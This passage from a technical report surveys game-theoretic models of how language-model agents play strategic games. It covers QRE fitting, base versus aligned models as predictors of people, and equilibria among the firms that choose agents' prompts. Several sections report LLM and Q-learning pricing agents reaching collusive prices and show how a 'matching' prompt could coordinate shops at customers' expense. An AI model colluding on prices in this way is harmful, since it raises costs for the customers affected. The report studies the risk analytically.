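| Cognitive hierarchy with logit noise | 2 | 72.9% | 0.822 |

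The cognitive hierarchy scores lower here than in the 2019 paper partly because it had to predict the frequency of every action, which is harder than predicting single choices. Logit level-1 beats the plain cognitive hierarchy on both measures. Adding higher levels of reasoning to logit level-1 improves completeness by only 0.2 percentage points but makes the model noticeably better at fitting random data, so the second parameter mostly adds flexibility. All three models rule out far more than prospect theory, a popular account of how people value gambles. Prospect theory was 95% complete on one set of gambles, but its restrictiveness was only 0.29.

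The number of parameters in a model is a poor measure of its flexibility. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated data from two theories of choice under risk that have two parameters each. When the less flexible theory had generated the data, standard criteria that penalize the number of parameters selected it only 48% of the time. Cross-validation, which scores predictions on held-out data, selected it 68% of the time, and a criterion that penalizes each theory for the range of data it could have fitted selected it 99% of the time. A model can also be less flexible than its parameter count suggests. Correlated QRE, for example, has four parameters in a two-by-two game but cannot fit every pattern of play.

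Cueva's criterion also gives a single ranking of models. With completeness and restrictiveness, one model can be more complete while the other is more restrictive, and researchers then have to decide how much flexibility to accept for a better fit.

### QRE with unrestricted errors

The logit formula is one version of QRE. In every version, each action's expected payoff gets a random error, and the player chooses the action whose payoff plus error is highest. The logit version assumes a particular distribution for the errors, the same for every action. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that without this assumption, the theory predicts nothing about a single game. Whatever the players do, as long as they take every action some of the time, some distribution of errors makes their behaviour a QRE. This remains true if the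 errors must average zero and also either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for each action.

Suppose Column plays Heads 35% of the time in unequal matching pennies, so Heads is worth 1.4 to Row and Tails is worth 0.65, but Row plays Tails 90% of the time. Suppose also that the error on Tails is always 0, while the error on Heads is −1 with a probability of 90% and +9 with a probability of 10%, which averages zero. Nine times in ten, Heads seems to be worth 0.4 and Row plays Tails. One time in ten, it seems to be worth 10.4 and Row plays Heads. With these errors, the theory fits exactly, even though Row usually chooses an action worth less than half as much as the alternative.

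A good fit in one game, however many times people play it, supports only the combination of QRE with assumptions about the errors, and is impressive only if those assumptions rule out many patterns of choices. Haile and colleagues do not conclude that QRE is wrong. Under logit QRE, a player never chooses the worse of two actions more often than the better one, which is why the model could not fit the Row player in this example. *Regular* QRE is a broader class that keeps this property without the exact logit formula, and *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes a game in which no regular QRE fits people's choices.

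According to Haile and colleagues, the most promising tests keep the errors fixed while the game changes. Many studies of people instead estimate a new λ for every set of payoffs, and the studies that kept the errors fixed had mixed results. When Jia and colleagues compared 22 language models, they also fitted their two parameters separately for each game. Separate fitting lets the parameters adjust to each game, so it does not show whether the estimates for one game would have predicted behavior in the next.

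A stricter test sets the parameters before anyone sees the new data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, did this for theories of how people value gambles, using parameter values from earlier studies. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept 3%. The rival's fit had come almost entirely from adjusting its parameters. Researchers can't run an equally good test on a new language model until there are enough published estimates to indicate what parameter values to expect.

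### Transfer to new payoffs, prompts and players

A model that passes a held-out test in one setting can fail in another. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measure how well a model transfers by fitting it in some settings and testing it in a new one. They divide its error by the lowest error any of the compared methods achieves when fitted directly to the new setting, so a ratio of 1 is about the best possible.

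In data on how different groups of people valued gambles, random forests, a flexible machine-learning method, predicted slightly better than prospect theory within most groups. Across groups, the middle 90% of ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for random forests. The difference almost disappeared when all the groups had faced the same gambles, so the random forests' weakness was in predicting for new gambles rather than new people. If the same is true of games, a neural network fitted to a language model's choices in one payoff table may predict best for that table but be unreliable for others.

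A precise estimate may not carry over to games with new payoffs. On their pooled data, Wright and Leyton-Brown put the average level in the cognitive hierarchy between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99% probability. (This range comes from their detailed analysis and differs from the 0.51 to 0.59 in their introduction, quoted earlier.) But the median estimate was 1.43 for one of the source experiments and 0.22 for the four games with more than five actions per player. An obvious test for language models is to vary the size of the payoffs, since Foster's results suggest that a logit rule with a fixed λ would fail it.

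A descriptive model fitted to one prompt can fail completely on another, even when a game theorist would regard the two prompts as the same game. Gemma 4's sensitivity to the order in which the prompt lists the actions shows this. The test is to fit the descriptive model on some wordings, score it on others, and report the worst score as well as the average.

A descriptive model fitted to one version of a language model may not predict the next version's choices. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, forecasting Gemini 3 Flash's choices from Gemini 2.0 Flash's cooperation rate of 8.3% would give an error of 1.45, more than twice the 0.69 from assuming a 50% rate. Developers often release new versions within months, so a published estimate may be out of date before anyone uses it. A descriptive model would be more useful if its structure stayed the same between versions and researchers needed only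 a small new sample to update its parameters.

A single λ can describe a mixture of players badly even if it fits their average behavior. Suppose half the agents in a market always choose the better of two actions, while the other half choose at random. Together they choose the better action 75% of the time, however large its advantage. If the advantage is 1, a logit rule with λ = 1.1 also predicts 75%. If the advantage is 3, the same rule predicts 96%, but the true figure is still 75%. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer) extends QRE to players who differ in how sharply they respond to payoffs. In one version, players know how these differences are distributed, and in the other, they underestimate how sharply other players respond. Researchers would need a model of this kind for a market where firms use language models from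 several developers, and they would have to test it on mixtures they had not used for fitting.

### Base and aligned models as predictors of people

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human subjects, so it matters whether a descriptive model of one also predicts the other. It may predict the other less well, as the rock-paper-scissors programs did.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well base and aligned language models predict people's decisions. A *base* model is trained only to predict the next token of text, while an *aligned* model is trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. The researchers tested 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and its aligned version, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. Each prompt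 gave the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. The researchers then recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", without letting it reason first.

They also tested the pairs on one-shot games and on choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent. In each comparison, the winner was the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices.

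| Setting | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion of a buyer by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with two actions each | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in multi-round games, but aligned models won about four fifths of the comparisons in one-shot games. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In bargaining, aligned models won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions, and base models won 82 to 4 on later ones. The prompt format doesn't explain the result, since base models still won five to one when both models in a pair received identical plain text.

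Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts a model's predictions towards normative behaviour. This makes the predictions more accurate when people behave roughly as theory recommends, and less accurate when they retaliate, bluff or return favours. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with Nash equilibrium, compared with averages of 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models.

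In that last comparison, the researchers used the mixed equilibrium for the third of the one-shot games that had several pure equilibria. Being closer to this forecast is not obviously more normative, because the mixed equilibrium can move in an implausible direction when payoffs change. In the stag hunt from the start of this report, raising the payoff for hunting hare from 1 to 1.5 raises the mixed-equilibrium probability of hunting *stag* from 50% to 75%.

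Base models may also have won because they are trained to continue patterns in text, and from the second round on, the prompt contained the person's earlier behaviour. A buyer who has bought in five rounds running will probably buy again, and a model can predict that from the earlier choices alone, without modelling reciprocity. Comparing the language models with a rule that repeats each person's last choice, or uses that person's average so far, would show how much this matters.

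Correlation scores also don't measure how close a model's predictions are to people's actual behaviour. If people accept three offers 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, a model that predicts 49%, 50% and 51% has a perfect correlation with their behaviour but is hardly better than a coin toss. So we can't infer from the wins which models would have the higher likelihood. The 235 wins are also not independent evidence, because 97 of them come from Alibaba's Qwen family. People in the longer games were playing against language models or strategies derived from GPT-4, usually without knowing it, so the results may not hold for play between people.

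The gap is large enough that researchers who simulate people in repeated games should not assume an aligned model is the best choice. But the study only tests how well language models predict people, and does not test any method of predicting language models' own behavior. A base model that forecasts human bargaining well may still poorly predict how aligned agents bargain with each other.

### Prediction and explanation

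A model can predict well for the wrong reasons. Quantal level-k was the best of the standard models in Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison, but its fitted parameters were hard to believe. The typical estimate of level-1 players' precision was 0.16, while the estimate of what level-2 players believed it to be was 0.05. Perhaps people greatly overestimate how noisy others are, or, as Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest, level-2 players expect to meet some level-0 players as well. The model has no parameter for that belief, and a low precision has a similar effect. A version that let players reason about all lower levels predicted held-out games better with two parameters than the original did with five.

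A company that plans to change something should care which explanation of its agents' behavior is right, because explanations that predict the same current play can predict different responses to a change. It may not care if it only wants to forecast its agents' prices next week. As we saw, level-k and QRE can both produce a Row player who chooses Heads 72% of the time in matching pennies. If Column's prompt were rewritten so that Column always played Tails, and Row could see this in a record of earlier games, QRE predicts that Row would switch towards Tails. A strict level-1 player would keep playing Heads because it responds to an imagined opponent rather than the real one.

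Such interventions are easy to run on language models. A researcher can rerun a decision and change only the opponent's record, the prize or a passage of the model's reasoning, as Fish and colleagues did with their passage about price wars. Alignment is also an intervention, but it changes so much about a model at once that comparing the base and aligned models cannot show which change mattered.

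Researchers can also look inside open-weight models. Level-1 implies that Row expects Column to play Heads half the time, whereas QRE implies that Row expects Column's true rate, so reading Row's belief reliably from the network would help to decide between them. But a network may contain information that it doesn't use. A stronger test would alter the internal representation of the belief and check whether the choice changes. If Row's belief that Column will play Heads fell from 35% to 10%, the expected payoff from Heads would fall from 1.4 to 0.4 and the payoff from Tails would rise from 0.65 to 0.9. A Row player that responds to this belief should then favour Tails. If it kept choosing Heads, something other than this belief would be driving its choice, even if a belief-based model had predicted its earlier choices well.

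## Equilibria among the people who choose prompts and policies

A descriptive model may predict how an agent will play under a given prompt, but not which prompt the agent's owner will choose. That choice is often strategic, because the best prompt for a firm's pricing agent depends on how its rivals' agents behave. One proposal is therefore to measure how the agents play, then apply equilibrium analysis to the game among the people or firms who deploy them.

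In this game, a deployer's action is a *policy*, a choice of model, prompt and settings. The payoff is what the resulting agent earns on average against the other deployers' agents. The policies are in equilibrium if no deployer could earn more by replacing only their own. *CoopEval* (2026), for example, has each player select a language model to play on its behalf, and tabulates the payoffs for each pair of models.

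The agents need not maximize anything or hold correct beliefs. Even an agent that always takes the first option on a list is a policy with a measurable payoff. The analysis assumes rationality only of the deployers, who have money at stake and can test alternatives before choosing one.

### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

The standard way to build such a game is empirical game-theoretic analysis, which researchers developed in the early 2000s for auctions and markets too complicated to solve on paper. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey the method. In outline, an analyst does the following:

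1. List some candidate policies for each player.
2. Simulate every combination of these policies many times.
3. Average each player's payoffs for each combination, and calculate the margin of error.
4. Solve the resulting table for its equilibria, as for any other game.
5. Search for an unlisted policy that would earn more against the solution. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 2.

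The most that any player could gain by switching alone is called the *regret* of a combination. It is zero in equilibrium.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of three auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of the items they already hold. The researchers started with fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination. In the only equilibrium, everyone uses 0.3 and earns 51.5. A bidder who switched to 0.5 would earn 44.2. The researchers also simulated a fraction of 0.4, which earned 50.48 against two bidders using 0.3, so a bidder would not gain by switching to 0.4 either. But 0.3 was the lowest of the original fractions, so trying a lower one is an obvious further test.

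The number of policy combinations grows quickly. Five identical firms with ten policies each have 2,002 distinct combinations. Checking a proposed solution takes far fewer simulations. If all five firms use the same policy, the analyst needs to simulate only that combination and the nine in which one firm switches.

Step 5 is the hardest, because nobody can list every possible prompt. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose new strategies. Their program solves the game for the current list of strategies, repeatedly prompts the model for a response to strategies drawn from the solution, adds the most common response to the list and solves the game again. They used Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, and newer models may propose better strategies. The most common response doesn't necessarily have the highest payoff, so the search can miss a policy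 that a player would gain by switching to.

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) argues that analysts should judge a list of strategies as a whole, by finding the combination of listed strategies with the least regret when players may also switch to unlisted ones. This is often too hard to calculate in large games.

### Two shops with two prompts

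Suppose two online shops sell similar goods and use the same language model to set prices. Each shop can give the model a cautious prompt, which warns against price wars, or an aggressive one, which tells it to win customers from the rival. An analyst simulates 50 ten-week markets for each pairing and records the average weekly profit in thousands of dollars:

| Own prompt | Rival is cautious | Rival is aggressive |
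|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| **Aggressive** | 10.4 | 7.0 |

At face value, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A shop earns more with the aggressive prompt whatever its rival does, so both shops use it and earn 7.0 instead of 10.0.

But these averages are uncertain. If profits vary between simulated markets with a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of about 0.28, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.4. Against an aggressive rival, the aggressive prompt's advantage is 1.0, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.8. Against a cautious rival, the advantage is 0.4, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.2. If the true advantage against a cautious rival is negative, the game is a stag hunt, and both shops staying cautious is also an equilibrium. The analyst therefore can't tell whether competition will force profits down to 7.0 or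 they could stay at 10.0.

If the aggressive prompt really earned 0.2 less than the cautious one against a cautious rival, an experiment of this size would still have a 31% chance of showing that it earned more. The analyst would need about 800 markets per pairing to narrow the interval to ±0.2. Running both prompts on the same simulated customers would reduce that number, because much of the random variation in demand would cancel out.

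Sampling error can also make a new policy look like an improvement when it isn't. Suppose the analyst tests 20 rewordings of the aggressive prompt against an aggressive rival, again in 50 markets each, and all of them really earn 7.0. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to earn about 7.5. The analyst should therefore test the winner again in new markets before adding it to the list.

A third prompt could change the conclusion more than any of these errors. A *matching* prompt is an instruction to keep the price high unless the rival cuts, and then to match the cut. Suppose a shop using it earns 10.0 against a cautious or matching rival and 6.5 against an aggressive one. Suppose also that, against a matching shop, an aggressive shop earns 7.5 and a cautious shop earns 10.0. Both shops using the matching prompt, and earning 10.0 each, then becomes an equilibrium, and both using the aggressive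 prompt remains one.

The search in step 5 would not have found the better equilibrium. Starting from two aggressive shops, the analyst would test the matching prompt, see that it earns 6.5 instead of 7.0, and stop. This search only checks whether one solution remains an equilibrium, so to find others, analysts should also start it from combinations that are not equilibria.

### Letting firms choose their pricing algorithms

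*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) used this method to study whether firms would choose pricing algorithms that collude. Most of the analysis concerns Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error which price pays best after each pair of prices. Each policy combined a type of pretrained algorithm with a speed of adapting to a new rival. Games lasted up to 10,000 rounds, roughly three months of price changes every 15 minutes. The researchers measured collusion by profit, with 0% set at the one-round equilibrium profit and 100% at the monopoly profit.

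With ten policies and equal costs, it was an equilibrium for both firms to choose an algorithm that had learned to collude but was easy to exploit, and to let it adapt quickly. Collusion then reached about 70%. Luo and colleagues later added versions with lower initial estimates of future profit, as if the rival would cooperate less. The easily exploited algorithm was no longer an equilibrium choice. Firms did better with algorithms that were harder to exploit, and there was less collusion, so an analysis limited to the original ten policies would have overestimated the danger.

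The same study also gives a good reason to analyze how firms choose their policies. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found 75.9% collusion even when one firm's costs were twice the other's, but both firms used the same algorithm with the same settings. When Luo and colleagues let firms with unequal costs choose their policies, the low-cost firm chose a competitive one and collusion did not persist. Predictions that hold policies fixed can therefore fail because a firm would prefer a different policy. In a separate analysis of language-model agents with equal costs, at least one equilibrium again led to collusion.

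### Zhu's LLM-Nash games

Quanyan Zhu's *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* formalizes equilibrium between people who write prompts. Zhu states that if each player has a finite list of prompts, at least one equilibrium exists in which players may choose prompts at random. This follows from Nash's 1950 theorem, because the prompts can be treated like actions. Zhu also shows that against a fixed opponent, a player who chooses the best prompt never earns more than one who directly chooses the best probabilities for each action, and might earn less, because prompts may be unable to produce some of those probabilities.

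Zhu's only example is rock-paper-scissors, with two prompts per player. Zhu says the probabilities for each prompt come from a language model, but doesn't name the model or describe how it produced them. One prompt makes player A choose Paper 60% of the time and Rock and Scissors 20% each. One of player D's prompts makes D choose Paper 40% of the time and Rock and Scissors 30% each. When the players use these prompts, A wins 32% of the time and loses 32%, so A's average payoff is 0, but Zhu reports about 0.075 and presents the pair as an equilibrium that differs from the usual one. A's average payoff is also 0 for the other three pairs of prompts, so every pair is an equilibrium. If A did average 0.075, D would gain by switching to the other prompt, which makes D choose each throw equally often, and the pair would not be an equilibrium.

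Zhu's point is clearer in the unequal game of matching pennies. Suppose Row's owner can choose between prompts that produce Heads 72% or 90% of the time, and Column's owner between prompts that produce it 35% or 45% of the time. Row's owner does best with the 90% prompt and Column's with the 35% prompt, whichever prompt the other uses. These choices are an equilibrium between the owners, although the agents' play is far from the game's Nash equilibrium, in which Row plays Heads 50% of the time and Column 20%. Giving either owner another prompt could change the owners' equilibrium, so the accuracy of such a forecast depends on knowing which prompts they have.

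### Irrigation on the Amu Darya

*LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) adds language models to a simulation of nine farming households on the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Households upstream take water first, and the rest flows into a lake where households can fish. The paper compares outcomes over 100 simulated years under different methods for deciding how many fields each household irrigates, and it proves no theorem.

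In one version, language models decided directly, and in the other they first described the situation as a game and then chose a strategy in it. The researchers tested both versions with three models and three prompts, which told the model to be altruistic, balanced or purely self-interested. In each of the 18 cases, at least one household ended in debt.

In the "expert-guided" version, the researchers wrote the payoff formula themselves, and the program Gambit calculated equilibria for pairs of neighbours. Most households fell into debt without a tax on irrigation, but with a moderate tax all nine prospered and could both farm and fish. Shi and colleagues conclude that changing payoffs works better than changing prompts.

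The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the taxed households followed a solver and the prompted ones followed a language model. The solver responds to a tax because it calculates the equilibrium of whatever payoffs it receives. To find out whether language models also respond, the researchers would have to impose the same tax on the households that the models control. The expert-guided version also leaves out the central step of empirical game-theoretic analysis, because its payoffs come from a formula instead of from simulations of competing policies.

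### Steering a population of models

*LLM Active Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, aims to change the equilibrium as well as predict it. Several models run social media accounts, and each chooses how much weight to give the views of different groups of people. Model *m*'s payoff from its weights *w*ₘ is

uₘ = β_A a·wₘ − β_I wₘ·Cwₘ − β_D Σ wₘ·wⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other models *j*. The first term rewards appealing to popular groups, whose appeal is in *a*. The second penalizes combining groups whose views conflict, as recorded in the matrix *C*, and the third penalizes resembling the other models. A platform could change the three β values by changing how it ranks posts.

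Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from a few exceptional values, there is at most one equilibrium in which every model gives every group some weight, and that all models choose the same weights in it. Suppose there are two models and two groups, the groups' appeals are 0.6 and 0.4, β_A is 4, and β_D is 1. With only two groups, the penalty for conflicting views is the same whatever the weights. In this equilibrium, both models give the larger group a weight of 90% and the smaller group 10%. If the platform doubles the penalty for similarity, the weights become 70% and 30%.

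The example also has an equilibrium in which one model serves only the larger group and the other serves only the smaller one. At the original β values, and leaving out the constant penalty, the models earn 2.4 and 1.6 in this equilibrium, compared with 1.5 each when they choose the same weights. Wang and colleagues mostly set aside equilibria with zero weights, on the grounds that these necessarily exclude a group. But here each group is still served by one of the models. A platform that relied on the same-weights equilibrium could be steering towards an outcome that is worse for both models.

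The paper's measurements are inputs to this formula. The researchers trained models to represent different groups, then used survey questions to compare the models' answers with each other and with people's. No agent in the study chose any weights. When the paper reports that reasoning models worsen exclusion, it means that the formula gave some group less than 5% weight at 4.5% of the tested β values for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary version. To test the forecast, researchers would have to let agents compete for attention and see which groups they served.

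### When one provider advises both sides

The players could also be the AI companies whose models advise many people at once. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case theoretically. Clients in each role of a game meet at random and follow their provider's instructions, and each provider wants the highest total payoff for its own clients. If every provider advises clients in only one role, such as buyers, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, but new outcomes are possible when a provider advises clients in more than one role.

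In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get −2 if they cooperate and −4 if they defect, while a lone cooperator gets −5 and a lone defector gets 0. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises the remaining 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small provider's average −0.4.

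An analyst who treated each client as a player would predict that everyone defects. The same payoffs therefore lead to different forecasts depending on who makes the decisions in the market, which the payoff table doesn't specify. Shaki and colleagues say they are not describing current deployments, and a real provider may care more about subscriptions than about its clients' payoffs.

The problem of multiple equilibria remains when the players are the people who choose prompts and policies. Shaki and colleagues prove that a version of the folk theorem also holds for patient providers who interact repeatedly.

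### Whether deployers will find the best policy

Firms may be better at pursuing profit than their agents are, but they still may not find an equilibrium policy. In the example of the two shops, switching to the aggressive prompt against a cautious rival gains $400 a week. If real profits vary as much as simulated ones and a shop can learn only from its own sales, it would need about 200 ten-week trials of each prompt before a difference of that size reached two standard errors. A retailer with hundreds of products could run these trials side by side, but a small shop would probably keep whatever prompt its software came with.

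Regret measures how much a deployer loses by not optimizing. If regret is large, competition is likely to push deployers towards a better policy. If it is smaller than the cost of testing and switching, deployers may keep their current policies indefinitely, and the analyst should report every combination of policies with low regret as a possible outcome.

Whether deployers choose equilibrium policies is an empirical question, as it was for the agents. Luo and colleagues, Zhu, Shi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Shaki and colleagues don't answer it, because none of them observed real deployers making a choice. A researcher could start with records of the prompts firms used and how each firm changed its prompts after a rival did.

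### When deployers act on the forecast

Deployers may also change their policies in response to a forecast. Suppose a trade magazine correctly reports that 80% of shops use the cautious prompt, and no shop has thought of the matching prompt. A shop that believes the report and trusts the measured profits expects 9.7 from the aggressive prompt and 9.2 from the cautious one, so it switches. If enough shops switch, the report is no longer true. A forecast that every shop will use the aggressive prompt does not have this problem, because a shop that believes it has no reason to choose a different prompt.

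The best argument for using equilibrium at the level of deployers is that a forecast everyone believes and responds to optimally can come true only if it is an equilibrium. A purely descriptive forecast may be more accurate while it is private but less accurate once it is public.

When there are several equilibria, publishing a forecast can help determine which one occurs. With the matching prompt available, a shop choosing between matching and aggression should match if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will match too. A credible prediction that shops will match prices could therefore raise their profits from 7.0 to 10.0, at their customers' expense. The prediction would coordinate the shops' choices, as the coin toss does in a correlated equilibrium, so if it came true, that would be weak evidence that the analyst had understood the market.

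New prompts can also invalidate the measurements behind a forecast. This resembles the Lucas critique in economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another. Manoranjan and Gaikwad report that a single yes-or-no choice in designing the prompt changed the rate at which language-model agents reached equilibrium by up to 90 percentage points. A precision parameter or learning rule fitted under the cautious prompt may be useless for predicting the agent's play under the prompt that replaces it.

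Testing the descriptive model on randomly reworded prompts would underestimate this risk, because deployers don't choose new prompts at random. They look for prompts that earn more than their current ones, including prompts that work for reasons not captured in the model. A better test would recruit people to act as deployers, show them the forecast and pay them according to their agents' profits. The researchers could then measure the agents again under the new prompts, publish a revised forecast and repeat. If the prompts stopped changing and the last forecast was accurate, that would be direct evidence that equilibrium can predict deployers' choices.
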